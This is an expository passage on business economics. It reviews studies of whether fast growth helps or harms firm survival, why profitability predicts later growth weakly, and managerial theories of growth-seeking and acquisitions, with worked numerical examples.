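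Part of the gap may arise because firms that stay open longer have more chances to hire. In a hypothetical example where hiring has no effect on survival, 15% of firms close each year, and 20% of the remaining firms without employees then make their first hire. After six years, 58% of the firms that ever hired are still open, compared with 19% of those that never did. Later researchers mostly avoid this problem by measuring growth in one period and survival in the next.

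### How growth can help or harm

Growing sales bring in cash and help cover fixed costs such as rent. They also give a new firm a track record, which makes banks more willing to lend to it and better workers more willing to join.

However, growth often uses up cash before it brings any in. Coad and colleagues note that customers often pay about 90 days after an order is complete. Suppose a workshop sells $100,000 of goods a month and pays its costs of $90,000 immediately. If its sales suddenly double, it will spend $180,000 a month for the next three months while collecting only $100,000 a month from earlier orders, so it will need another $240,000. Even with its profit doubled to $20,000 a month, it will take a year to earn that money back.

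The workshop could still grow quickly without borrowing if it grew steadily. Its costs are 90% of current sales, and its receipts equal its sales three months ago. Receipts therefore cover costs as long as sales grow by no more than about 11% (1/0.9 = 1.11) every three months, which compounds to 52% a year. If costs were 95% of sales, the limit would be 23% a year. New equipment and larger stocks would lower both limits.

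Fast growth creates other problems. Managers can train only so many new people at once, and a firm hiring quickly may take people it would otherwise have turned down. Banks charge fast-growing firms higher interest. Expansion is hard to reverse, because dismissing staff is often costly and second-hand machines sell at a loss.

When a firm's fast growth comes from taking large risks, slowing down will not save it unless it also gives up those risks.

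### New British ventures

Coad and colleagues expected these drawbacks to outweigh the benefits at very high growth rates, so that survival would first rise with growth and then fall. They divided their British ventures into ten equal groups by sales growth between the first and second years. Only 47% of the slowest-growing group survived into the third year. Survival was highest in the seventh or eighth group. The two fastest-growing groups had above-average survival, but below that peak.

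The safest firms were growing fairly fast. A quarter of the ventures increased their sales by more than 43% that year, and a tenth more than doubled them. Most of the firms were tiny, with median first-year sales of just under £40,000, so one or two new customers could produce that much growth.

The differences between the faster-growing groups were too small to be certain from this comparison alone. Coad and colleagues therefore combined all the years and controlled for sales before the growth, the founders' background and other characteristics. They analyzed the fastest-growing quarter of firms separately from the rest.

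Their estimates can be read as a comparison of two similar firms that start a year with equal sales, one of which ends it with twice the sales of the other. Among the slower-growing three quarters of firms, the one that grew more had about 58% higher odds of surviving the next year (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing). Among the fastest-growing quarter, its odds of surviving were about 22% lower, and its odds of defaulting on its debts were about 2.5 times as high.

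The defaults matter because some owners of fast-growing firms might have closed their accounts after selling the business at a profit. Such sales do not seem to explain the result, since none of the ventures sold shares on a stock market, and exits in the fastest-growing group tended to follow volatile revenue and unauthorized overdrafts.

When Coad and colleagues measured growth over three years instead of one, faster growth within the top quarter had no significant relationship with survival. They suggest that short bursts of growth are dangerous but sustained growth is not. However, only firms that survived three years have a three-year growth rate, and about half the ventures had closed by then. A firm that tripled its sales in its second year and collapsed in its third would be missing from this test, as they acknowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence that sustained fast growth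 is safe.

### Dutch firms and the size they gained

Zhou and van der Zwan (2019), in *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, studied employment growth in a much larger sample of about 5.8 million yearly observations of Dutch firms. They excluded firms that had merged, made acquisitions or restructured, so the growth was organic. They measured each firm's growth over three years and recorded whether it closed in the following year. On average, 6.9% did. Firms that had grown by about 37% a year were the least likely to close.

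That estimate comes from a model that holds constant the firm's size after it has grown. Leaving out the other control variables, the published equation is

ln(odds of exit) = constant − 0.867g + 1.157g² − 0.250 ln(S),

where g is the average annual growth rate (0.2 for 20%) and S is the firm's size at the end of the three years. The first two terms in g reach their minimum at 0.867/(2 × 1.157), or 0.37. But the last term shows that larger firms are less likely to exit, and a firm that has grown is larger than it was. The 37% figure leaves out this benefit.

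To include it, write S₀ for size before the growth. Three years of growth at rate g give S = S₀(1 + g)³, so

ln(S) = ln(S₀) + 3 ln(1 + g).

Substituting this into the equation gives the full effect of growth for firms that started at the same size:

−0.867g + 1.157g² − 0.750 ln(1 + g).

The minimum is where the slope of this expression is zero:

−0.867 + 2.314g − 0.750/(1 + g) = 0.

The solution is g = 0.58, so exit risk is lowest when a firm grows about 58% a year. At that rate, it would be almost four times as large after three years. The table shows the difference for a firm that would have a 7% chance of exit if it did not grow. The last column is an illustration calculated from the published coefficients, and Zhou and van der Zwan did not report it.

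| Annual growth over three years | Chance of exit, final size held constant | Chance of exit, counting the size gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| 37% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 58% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| 75% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 118% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| 150% | 21.7% | 12.2% |

Among firms of the same final size, growing more than 75% a year looks more dangerous than not growing. When the effect of the size gained is included, the threshold rises to about 118% a year, a rate that would make a firm ten times as large in three years.

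Zhou and van der Zwan also ran a version that controls for firm size before the growth instead of after it. Its coefficients imply a safest growth rate of 59% and a limit of 119%, almost the same as in the illustration.

These percentages don't translate directly into growth in the number of employees. Zhou and van der Zwan added one to every firm's employment to include sole traders, whose size would otherwise be zero. A business that went from one employee to four grew by 59% a year, but they counted it as going from two to five, or 36% a year. The difference is large for very small firms, and 94% of observations were of firms with fewer than ten employees.

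### How fast is too fast

The safest growth rate also depends heavily on how growth is calculated. Zhou and van der Zwan repeated the analysis with log growth, with only firms that had not shrunk, and with growth rates sorted into bands. The table shows each version with the same correction applied.

| Version of the Dutch analysis | Safest annual growth, final size held constant | Safest annual growth, counting the size gained |
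|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth | 37% | 58% |
| Log growth | 11% | 29% |
| Percentage growth, no shrinking firms | 0% | 59% |
| Bands of percentage growth | 0% to 10% | 10% to 20% |

The correction raises the safest growth rate in every version, most of all when the sample excludes shrinking firms. In that sample, any growth seems to increase the risk of exit when final size is held constant, but counting the size gained makes growth of up to about 127% a year safer than no growth.

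The bands probably give the best estimate of the safest growth rate. The other versions fit a single smooth curve, so its shape at high growth rates depends partly on firms that grew little or shrank, and only 17.5% of the observations were of growing firms. The correction for the bands is rougher, because it assumes that size protects firms as much as in the main model. On that assumption, firms that grew by 10% to 20% a year had about 22% lower odds of exit than firms that stood still or shrank slightly. In the faster bands, the odds ranged from about 15% lower to 13% higher. The Dutch data therefore suggest that firms growing modestly tend to be safer than those that don't grow, while firms growing very fast are about as safe as those that don't.

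Much of the U shape comes from shrinking firms, which had the highest exit rates. Many of them were probably failing already, so their decline was an early sign of exit rather than its cause. Growth may likewise reflect a firm's efficiency, as in the learning models, rather than help it survive. Controlling for starting size does not solve this problem, because two firms of the same size can have very different prospects.

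### When profit is a bad control

Final size is a bad control in the Dutch model because growth could help a firm survive by making it larger, and holding final size constant removes that effect. In the illustration, doubling in size every year for three years raises the chance of exit from 7% to 9.1% if final size is held constant, but lowers it to 5.6% if the effect of the added size is included.

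Coad and colleagues make the same objection to *Untangling the relationships among growth, profitability and survival in new firms* (Delmar, McKelvie and Wennberg, 2013), which concluded that growth reduces survival. The study held profitability constant, measured by return on assets. If a growing firm earns more and its profits keep it open, comparing equally profitable firms hides that benefit.

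This objection is serious because Delmar and colleagues also found that growth raised profitability and that profitability helped firms survive. *Slow and Steady Firms Win the Survival Race*, strategy+business' summary of the study, adds that larger firms were less likely to close. The harm that Delmar and colleagues found is therefore only part of growth's effect, and the total could be positive or negative.

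The size of the harm is also uncertain. According to strategy+business, a 1% increase in sales growth raised the probability of closing by 21% among the 13,153 new Swedish firms in the study. At that rate, a 10% increase would multiply the risk almost sevenfold, so the figure probably refers to a much larger change in sales.

The Swedish result may still be relevant to growth-seeking firms. An owner who pursues growth past the most profitable point gets more sales without more profit, and holding profitability constant isolates roughly this kind of growth. But firms that grew without becoming more profitable may also have had weaker products or worse managers, so the comparison does not show that growth itself caused the closures.

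### Results from other countries

The inverted U also appears outside Britain and the Netherlands. Pe'er, Vertinsky and Keil (2016), in *Growth and survival*, studied all new firms that entered Canadian manufacturing between 1984 and 1998. They found a curved relationship between growth and failure, and its shape depended on local competition and on how much other business was nearby. It is therefore unlikely that one growth rate is safe for all firms.

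In *The Effects of High Growth on New Business Survival*, Choi, Rapusinga and colleagues (2017) tracked establishments in the US state of Georgia from their opening in the 1990s until 2008. They found that those with high early employment growth were significantly less likely to fail later. According to Coad and colleagues, however, the study found that exit risk first fell and then rose as growth increased. These results can both be true if fast growers are safer than average but the very fastest are less safe than those just below them. Because the study tracked establishments rather than firms, its results are not directly comparable with those of the British and Dutch studies.

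An earlier Dutch study, *The Risk of growing fast* (De Kok, Zhou and colleagues, 2012), found no harm from fast growth. It used data from 1993 to 1999 and covered only firms whose employment was stable or growing. Two of the researchers later found the U shape in the larger Dutch dataset. The results may differ because of the period, the choice of firms or the measure of growth.

In *The Survival of New Plants*, Mata, Portugal and Guimaraes found that a new plant's current size predicted failure better than its size at opening. Among plants of the same current size, past growth still helped to predict survival. One explanation they suggest is that plants adjust their size gradually, so a plant that has been growing may continue to grow.

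### How fast-growing firms exit in Japan

A higher exit rate among fast-growing firms need not mean that more of them fail, because buyers may be acquiring many of them at high prices. Coad and Kato (2019), in *Growth paths and routes to exit*, tested this with Japanese companies founded between 2003 and 2010. They recorded 196 mergers, 165 voluntary liquidations and 174 bankruptcies in about 20,000 yearly observations.

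Coad and Kato found that growing Japanese firms were less likely to go bankrupt or liquidate voluntarily. Growing firms were also less likely to disappear in a merger after controlling for other characteristics, though the raw merger rate hardly varied with growth. Mergers in Japan are often rescues of struggling companies, so they are a poor sign of success. Voluntary closures include many near-failures, because small Japanese firms usually try to close before they reach bankruptcy, which has severe legal consequences.

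Faster growth went with a lower risk of exit up to a point, beyond which the risk rose. In the main regression, that point came only when sales almost quadrupled in a year, but the raw exit rates began to rise at much slower growth. Among the smaller firms, those that had grown or shrunk very fast since founding were more likely to go bankrupt than those in between.

Recent growth was a poor predictor of which firms would exit. About 0.8% of firms whose growth was at or above the median for two years went bankrupt the next year, compared with 1.1% of firms whose growth was below the median in both years. The models explained little of the variation in exit, even when they included age, size, industry and the founder's characteristics.

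### Growth achieved and growth sought

All these studies measure how much firms grew, but the prediction is about firms that seek growth. Firms can grow by luck, and firms that spend heavily on expansion can fail to grow. In the data, firms that tried to grow and failed are grouped with firms that never tried.

A hypothetical group of 400 firms shows how misleading this can be. Half of them try to expand. Of these 200 firms, 100 double in size, and 5 of those later exit. The other 100 spend money on expansion but do not grow, and 25 of them exit. Of the 200 firms that do not try to expand, 20 exit.

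| Group | Firms | Exits | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew fast | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Did not grow | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Tried to grow | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Did not try | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Trying to grow raises these firms' risk of exit by half, because failed attempts close more firms than successful ones save. A researcher who compared the firms by how fast they grew would instead conclude that fast growth cuts the risk by two thirds. Despite their higher risk of exit, the firms that tried to grow would end up with about 60% of the jobs if all the firms started with ten employees and the survivors that did not double stayed at that size.

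Studies can also overstate the danger of fast growth. If the fastest growers are mostly firms that took on one huge order by chance, their failures are weak evidence about firms that plan for growth and arrange the money beforehand.

To separate the two, researchers would have to record owners' ambitions before growth happens and then follow every firm, including those whose plans fail. In *How young firms achieve growth*, McKelvie, Brattström and Wennberg (2017) found that among 282 Swedish firms, a desire to grow led to actual growth through new products and informal innovation, but not through formal research and development. This supports step 2 of the prediction but does not show whether the ambitious firms were more likely to survive.

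## The weak link between profit and later growth

Profit and productivity have been poor predictors of growth among European and American manufacturers. Yet many theories of competition assume that the fittest firms grow faster. An efficient firm can undercut its rivals and win their customers, or it can match their prices and spend the extra profit on expansion.

### The replicator equation

Economists often describe this kind of competition with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

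change in s = A × s × (f − F).

Here s is a firm's market share and f is its fitness, which could be its productivity or its profitability. F is the average fitness of all firms in the market, weighted by their shares, and A is how strongly the market responds to differences in fitness. Firms with above-average fitness gain share, and the rest lose it.

Suppose two bakeries each have half of a town's bread market. One scores 1.1 on a productivity index and the other 0.9, so the average is 1.0. If A is 0.5, the better bakery gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points, in the first year. Its share passes 90% in the twenty-second year. If it had started with 1% of the market, it would have needed about 48 years to reach half, because in the equation a firm's gain each year is proportional to the share it already has.

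### French and Italian manufacturers

In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Coad (2007) tested the idea on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002, using profits as the measure of fitness. Past profits had a positive effect on the growth of sales and employment but a negative effect on the growth of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Growth had a strong positive effect on profits. *Disentangling the firm growth process*, which covers French manufacturers up to 2004, similarly reports that firms that hired more went on to sell more, and that higher sales raised their profits. A simple correlation between profit and growth may therefore come largely from growth causing profit.

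In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010), Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared firms only within narrow industries, such as footwear or machine tools. They measured growth by inflation-adjusted sales, productivity by value added per worker, and profitability by the share of sales left after paying for labor and bought-in inputs.

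When they divided an industry's firms into 15 equal groups by productivity, average growth was about the same in every group. They then ran regressions that gave each firm its own constant, to absorb lasting differences between firms. In almost every industry, firms grew faster when they were more productive or profitable, but the effect was small. The table shows their index of how much one measure accounts for the variation in another, averaged across industries.

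| Relationship | Italy, yearly | France, yearly | Italy, 4- to 5-year averages | France, 5-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and growth | 12% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Profitability and growth | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Productivity and profitability | 35% | 42% | 36% | 27% |

These figures are probably shares of the total variation in growth, because the formula that Bottazzi and colleagues use divides by the total. They instead treat the figures as shares of the variation that their whole model explains, which puts productivity's contribution to yearly growth mostly below 5%. On either reading, in the average industry at least 85% of the variation in growth is unrelated to profitability or productivity.

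Over several years rather than one, the link between profitability and growth was slightly weaker in Italy and about the same in France, and the link between productivity and growth was much weaker in both countries. If profits took a few years to pay for expansion, the links should have been stronger over the longer period. However, the firm constants make this a poor test of the replicator equation. If a firm is always 20% more productive than its rivals and always grows two percentage points faster, the firm's constant absorbs both differences and the regression shows no link between them. The comparison of 15 groups does not have this problem, and it also found no link.

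The constants accounted for much more of the variation in growth than productivity did. This could mean that some firms have a lasting tendency to grow, as step 1 of the prediction requires. But with three observations per firm, a separate constant for each firm would fit about a third of the variation even if growth were purely random, unless the calculation corrected for this.

### Levels and changes of productivity

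*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) examined 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. Its measure of productivity's effect also included the effect of a firm's average productivity. In the median industry, productivity accounted for 19% of the variation in sales growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain.

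Almost all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. In a typical industry, being 10% more productive this year was associated with about two percentage points more sales growth, but having been 10% more productive last year was associated with about two points less. A firm that was 10% ahead of its rivals in both years therefore grew no faster than they did, while a firm that had just pulled ahead by 10% grew about two points faster for that year only.

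Even this effect may arise because growth raises productivity, rather than because more efficient firms grow faster. A factory that receives a large order can often fill it with the same staff, so sales and value added per worker rise together. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that it would make their estimates too high.

They also measured how much selection contributed to the productivity of whole industries. An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve or if workers move to more productive firms. These are the two terms of the Price equation, and the movement of workers is the selection term. In the median industry, this movement accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The American and British figures are no higher than the French one, although their markets have a reputation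 for tougher competition. The calculation covers only firms present in two consecutive years, so it leaves out any gain from unproductive firms closing.

### Profit first or growth first

Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, studied how firms achieve both high profits and high growth. They followed several thousand Australian and Swedish businesses for up to three years in the 1990s. Profitable firms that were growing slowly were much more likely to achieve both than unprofitable firms that were growing fast. The unprofitable fast growers were much more likely to end up with low profits and low growth.

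The result has held up very well. Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin (2022), in *Questioning the Growth Dogma*, confirmed it in a sample of close to 40% of the European Union's small and medium-sized firms. Their data cover more than 650,000 firms in 28 countries, according to *Is “Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost” a Sound Strategy?*, an article from QUT, the Australian university where Davidsson and colleagues did the original research. The pattern appeared in every country and over every interval from one to seven years.

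Davidsson and colleagues suggest that a firm with high profits at a modest size probably has a better product or business model and can fund its growth with its own money. An unprofitable firm has to attract customers with low prices and heavy advertising, and pay for its growth with outside finance.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern could arise without it, because profitability persists much more than growth does. In Bottazzi and colleagues' data, a firm that was one point more profitable than average in one year was still about 0.95 points ahead in the next. For growth, the figure was less than 0.2. Suppose 80% of firms keep the same level of profitability, high or low, from one period to the next and a coin toss decides whether each firm's growth is high or low.

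| Starting position | High profit, high growth | High profit, low growth | Low profit, high growth | Low profit, low growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High profit, low growth | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Low profit, high growth | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, the profitable slow growers are four times as likely to end up with high profit and high growth, even though neither profit nor growth affects the other. Fast growth is a coin toss for both groups, but the unprofitable fast growers must also become profitable. To find out whether growth helps or hurts unprofitable firms, researchers would have to compare those that were growing with those that were not. Here, both have a 10% chance of reaching high profit and high growth.

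The finding is still a useful warning to owners who expect growth to make an unprofitable business profitable, because this rarely happens within a few years.

### Demand and exit among American plants

Foster and colleagues' study of American plants that make simple products provides stronger evidence of effective selection. The researchers knew how many boxes or tons of concrete each plant made, so they could separate its efficiency from demand for its products, meaning how much it would sell at a given price.

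Plants that were about to close were about 2% less efficient than plants at least 15 years old, but at the same price they would have sold only about 55% as much. Among plants in general, demand also varied much more than efficiency. A plant one standard deviation above another in demand would sell 4.3 times as much at the same price, while one with the same advantage in efficiency would make about 1.3 times as much from the same inputs.

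Among single-plant firms, new plants sold 41% less than old ones at a given price, but plants aged five to nine sold only 7% less. The gap narrowed partly because young plants with very low demand closed. About a third of young single-plant firms closed before the next census.

These results suggest that markets favor fit firms, if fitness includes demand for their products. The evidence is better for exit than for growth. Foster and colleagues infer a plant's demand from how much it sells, so a plant that sells more at an unchanged price has higher demand by definition. But a plant with low demand does not have to close, so the closure of so many such plants is informative.

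Selection for profit can work strongly through exit but weakly through growth, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually has to close, while a profitable firm can expand or stay as it is. Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. Twenty lose 5% on their sales, 40 earn 5% and 40 earn 15%. In one year, five of the loss-makers and one firm from each of the other groups close, and the rest grow at the same rate. The average margin rises from 7.0% to 7.6% because loss-makers close more often, even though profit has no effect on the survivors' growth. The firms earning 15% gain no market share relative to those earning 5%.

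### Why profitable firms do not expand more

A shortage of finance is probably not the main reason for the weak link between profit and later growth, at least among firms with 20 or more employees. If these firms could not borrow, they would depend on their own profits to expand, and the profitable ones would grow noticeably faster. Smaller firms may have more trouble getting finance. In Britain and the United States, Dosi and colleagues found that productivity explained growth somewhat better among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones, but in France they found little difference between the two groups.

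Some owners may not want their firms to grow, which would explain how a firm can earn high profits for years and stay the same size. Bottazzi and colleagues think such differences in ambition matter, but they could not test this because their records contain no information about what owners wanted.

Other firms have nowhere to expand. Bottazzi and colleagues give the example of Fiat and Ferrari, which both make cars but sell to different buyers. Even if Ferrari earns far more per worker, it cannot grow by taking Fiat's customers. If most industries consist of separate markets like these, comparing productivity across a whole industry will reveal little about growth. A firm that becomes more productive could still gain on its direct rivals, which fits Dosi and colleagues' finding that changes in productivity matter more than levels.

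The same finding would also make sense if efficient firms had already reached their best size. The efficient furniture maker in the section on learning models earns $660,000 a year with 25 workers and would earn less if it hired more. Its high profit and zero growth are both signs of good management. Dosi and colleagues treat their result as evidence against models such as Jovanovic's. That seems too strong, because a firm in his model grows when its estimate of its own efficiency rises and stops growing when the estimate settles. In such an industry, efficient firms have already grown larger than the others, and the replicator equation wrongly predicts that they will keep growing.

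Measurement error makes the link look weaker than it is, perhaps by a lot. At their best sizes, the efficient and inefficient furniture makers both take in $80,000 per worker, so a study that measured productivity by revenue per worker would find no difference between them. Similarly, if a plant cuts its costs and prices by 10%, it will attract customers, but the value of its output per worker may hardly change. The strong relationship between productivity and profitability in France and Italy does not prove that the measures are accurate, because both measures use the same figure for value added and so share its errors.

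### How fast expansion can change an industry

Growth is poor evidence that a firm is efficient. If productivity accounts for 5% of the variation in growth, and both follow normal distributions, the faster-growing of two randomly chosen firms will be the more productive one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even if productivity accounts for 12%, the figure is only 61%. Growth may also reduce later efficiency. In *Firm growth and productivity growth*, Coad and Broekel found that French manufacturers that added staff tended to have slower productivity growth afterward, although the result depended on how productivity was measured.

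A weak link also makes selection by expansion slow. In the first year of the bakery example, the better bakery's share grew by 5% and the other's shrank by 5%, a gap of ten points. With a gap of one point, the better bakery would take about 220 years to go from half the market to 90%, instead of 22. Few firms, products or technologies last that long. For a lasting appetite for growth to spread through an industry within a few decades, it would have to affect growth much more than a lasting lead in productivity does.

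But weak selection for profit also puts growth-seeking firms in less danger from more profitable rivals. In the 100-firm example, a firm that could earn 15% but spends two thirds of its profit on expansion is no more likely to close than if it kept that profit. If the spending makes it grow three points a year faster than an equally large rival, its share of their combined sales will rise from 50% to 60% in about 14 years. The extra growth would have to continue year after year, which is rare among real firms.

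## Why managers seek growth, and what limits it

A firm that spends most of its profit on expansion may be serving its managers better than its owners. In the 1930s, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means drew attention to large American companies whose shares were spread among many small investors. Professional managers ran these companies, and their interests could differ from the shareholders'. Around 1960, several economists modeled how such managers would use their freedom. Chirat (2020) describes these economists as an informal group who rejected the usual assumption that firms maximize profit.

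### Sales instead of profit

William Baumol noticed that when he asked managers how business was, they told him about sales rather than profit. In *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), he proposed that managers maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders.

Suppose a company can sell q thousand lamps a month at a price of 100 − q dollars. Each lamp costs $40 to make, and fixed costs are $100,000 a month. Monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, is

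q(100 − q) − 40q − 100 = 60q − q² − 100.

| Manager's goal | Lamps a month | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 30,000 | $70 | $2.1 million | $800,000 |
| Highest sales, with a profit of at least $700,000 | 40,000 | $60 | $2.4 million | $700,000 |
| Highest sales, with no minimum profit | 50,000 | $50 | $2.5 million | $400,000 |

With a minimum profit of $700,000, the sales-maximizing manager makes a third more lamps than the owners would want and gives up an eighth of the maximum profit. A small amount of extra output costs the owners little because profit changes slowly near its peak. The first thousand lamps above 30,000 cost them $1,000 a month, while the tenth thousand cost them $19,000.

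The two kinds of manager react differently to a rise in fixed costs. If rent goes up by $75,000 a month, the profit-maximizer still makes 30,000 lamps, because the rent is the same at any output. The sales-maximizer has to cut output to 35,000 and raise the price to $65 to get profit back to $700,000.

This model explains why a firm might be too large, but not why it would keep growing. In 1962, Baumol published a second model, in which managers maximize the growth of sales. Profit pays for that growth, so even a manager who cares only about growth won't let profit fall too far. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *Baumol’s Theory of Sales Revenue Maximisation*, sets out both models.

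### Growth and the threat of takeover

Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), assumed that managers want both fast growth and job security. In his model, as Koutsoyiannis (1975) summarizes it, they choose the highest rate at which demand for the firm's products and its supply of capital can grow together. The management team's skills and the managers' wish for job security limit this rate.

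Growth threatens their jobs when it lowers the share price. To grow faster, a firm has to launch more products and advertise more, and each extra effort earns less than the one before. It also has less cash left for dividends. Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year and the firm pays for growth out of its own profits. Its market value per dollar of assets is then

(return on assets − growth rate) / (10% − growth rate).

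The top line is this year's dividend per dollar of assets, and the bottom line allows for the growth of later dividends. In the table, the return on assets falls more and more steeply as growth rises.

| Growth a year | Return on assets | Dividend per $100 of assets | Market value per $100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% | $12.00 | $120 |
| 4% | 11.5% | $7.50 | $125 |
| 6% | 10.9% | $4.88 | $122 |
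| 7% | 10.5% | $3.47 | $116 |
| 8% | 10.0% | $2.00 | $100 |

Shareholders do best when the firm grows by 4% a year. If it grows by 7%, a buyer could take it over, replace the managers, slow growth to 4% and gain about $9 per $100 of assets. But the buyer must pay fees and offer shareholders more than the market price. If these costs come to about $9 per $100 of assets, the managers can grow the firm by up to 7% a year without much risk of a takeover.

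Growing at 7% a year instead of 4% is growth-seeking in the sense used here. It costs shareholders only about 7.5% of the firm's value, but makes the firm 77% larger after 20 years.

### Staff, perks and spare cash

Managers can also use their freedom in ways that do not increase sales. In Oliver Williamson's 1964 model, they value large staffs, expense accounts and money to invest as they like. The lamp company's manager could make the profit-maximizing 30,000 lamps and spend $100,000 a month on extra office staff. Williamson observed that in some companies with volatile demand, white-collar employment varied more than blue-collar employment over the business cycle. This would make sense if managers add office staff in good years and cut them in bad ones.

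Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, links managers' freedom to free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would want this cash paid out, but managers have reasons to keep it. A larger firm gives them more power and usually more pay, and lets them promote more of their subordinates. If they pay the cash out, they may later have to ask investors for more and justify their plans.

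Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought the companies a lot of cash. But oil consumption was falling, so the industry needed to shrink. The companies kept exploring heavily, although estimates from the early 1980s put the value of what they found at no more than 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, including retailers and makers of office equipment. When oil companies announced more exploration spending between 1975 and 1981, their share prices tended to fall, whereas other industrial firms' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment.

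Some of these losses came from bad luck, as Jensen acknowledges, and managers may have expected oil prices to keep rising. But share prices fell when the companies announced the spending, so investors already doubted that it was worthwhile.

Jensen saw debt as a remedy, because lenders can take a firm to bankruptcy court if its managers spend money owed as interest on expansion. Takeovers, or the fear of them, could also force managers to pay out cash. When Phillips, Unocal and Arco restructured by buying back shares and cutting investment, their shareholders gained 20% to 35% of the companies' market value.

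If Jensen is right, growth-seeking is often a result of success. His theory predicts that many acquirers will have performed exceptionally well beforehand, because that performance generated the cash for their acquisitions. A researcher who found that growth-seeking firms had been unusually successful could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that seeking growth had made them successful.

### Penrose's limit on the rate of growth

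Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that management limits how fast a firm can grow, even if nothing limits how large it can become. Managers who work together learn each other's strengths and how their firm operates. A firm cannot hire people who already have this knowledge, so its existing managers have to teach new ones while also planning the expansion and running the current business.

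Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers and needs 90 of them to run its current business. The other 10 can train newcomers, and each newcomer takes up half of one manager's time for a year. The firm can then add 20 managers a year. If the business grows in line with its management, the maximum growth rate is

share of managers' time to spare / manager-years needed per newcomer = 0.10/0.50 = 20% a year.

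This formula does not include firm size, so a firm with 1,000 managers and the same proportions can also grow by 20% a year. After 20 years at that rate, it would be 38 times as large.

If the firm with 100 managers hires 40 newcomers instead of 20, the newcomers will need 20 manager-years of training, but only 10 are available. Either they get half the training they need or the existing business loses 10 of the managers it depends on. Penrose expected efficiency to suffer in such cases. Growth should then slow while the firm absorbs its new managers, a pattern economists call the Penrose effect.

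*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* tested this on Japanese multinationals in the United States. Rapid expansion in one period reduced growth in the next in industries that were highly global and unionized and relied heavily on know-how that is hard to write down. Such know-how probably takes the longest to teach, so the result fits Penrose's explanation better than it fits a general tendency for growth to reverse. The reversals among small French firms and Swedish high-growth firms are weaker evidence, because one-time orders could have caused them.

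Penrose also gave a reason for growth that involves no conflict between managers and owners. Once a new factory is running smoothly, the managers who set it up have time to spare. The firm already pays them, so it can use them on the next project at little extra cost. Machines, buildings and specialists can also only be added in whole units, so a firm rarely has exactly the right amount of each. It therefore nearly always has something it could use more fully by expanding, which often benefits its owners.

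Penrose's limit matters for the prediction about growth-seeking firms because a firm that wants growth more does not grow correspondingly faster. If two firms can each absorb 20% more managers a year, the more ambitious one can outgrow its rival only up to that rate. Trying to grow faster than that makes the firm less efficient.

Firms can partly avoid the limit through acquisitions, because a purchased business comes with managers who already work together. A manager who wants to grow quickly can double a firm's size in a single deal, although combining the two management teams still takes time.

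### What managers gain from size

Executive pay is typically about 3% higher in a firm that is 10% larger. At that rate, a chief executive would earn about 23% more if the firm doubled. Suppose a chief executive earns $2 million a year and owns 0.1% of a company worth $1 billion. An acquisition doubles the company's size but costs its shareholders $50 million. The chief executive loses $50,000 on the shares but, if pay rises as expected, gains about $460,000 a year.

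However, pay may not rise in this way when a manager buys another company. Large firms may pay more because they hire abler managers. A decision that raises a firm's value by 1% adds $100 million at a $10 billion company but $1 million at a $100 million company, so the larger company can afford to bid more for talent. Larger firms would then pay more even if boards never rewarded growth for its own sake.

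Jensen cites better evidence from Kevin Murphy, who found in 1985 that executives' pay tended to rise more when their firms' sales grew faster. This is harder to explain by differences in managers' ability. But sales growth often benefits shareholders too, so boards may have been rewarding good performance.

### Losses from large acquisitions

If managers buy companies mainly to make their own firm bigger, its shareholders should lose money. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, studied 12,023 acquisitions by listed American companies between 1980 and 2001. They measured how much the buyer's market value changed over the three days around each announcement.

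Between 1998 and 2001, acquisitions lost the buyers' shareholders $240 billion, or about 12 cents for every dollar spent on them. Of the 4,136 acquisitions in those years, 87 lost more than $1 billion each and $397 billion altogether, while the rest gained $157 billion. A small number of giant companies therefore accounted for most of the losses. The average percentage return to buyers was slightly positive, so the typical acquisition gives little sign of growth-seeking.

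A companion study, *Do shareholders of acquiring firms gain from acquisitions?* (2003), found that shareholders of small firms did systematically better from acquisitions than those of large firms. This fits the theories of managerial freedom, because the owners of a small firm can usually watch its managers more closely.

The companies behind the 87 deals had gained $20 billion in value from acquisitions in the two years before those deals, but lost $110 billion on acquisitions in the two years after. Moeller and colleagues suggest that very high share prices gave the managers unusual freedom, and that the managers kept buying after they had run out of good targets.

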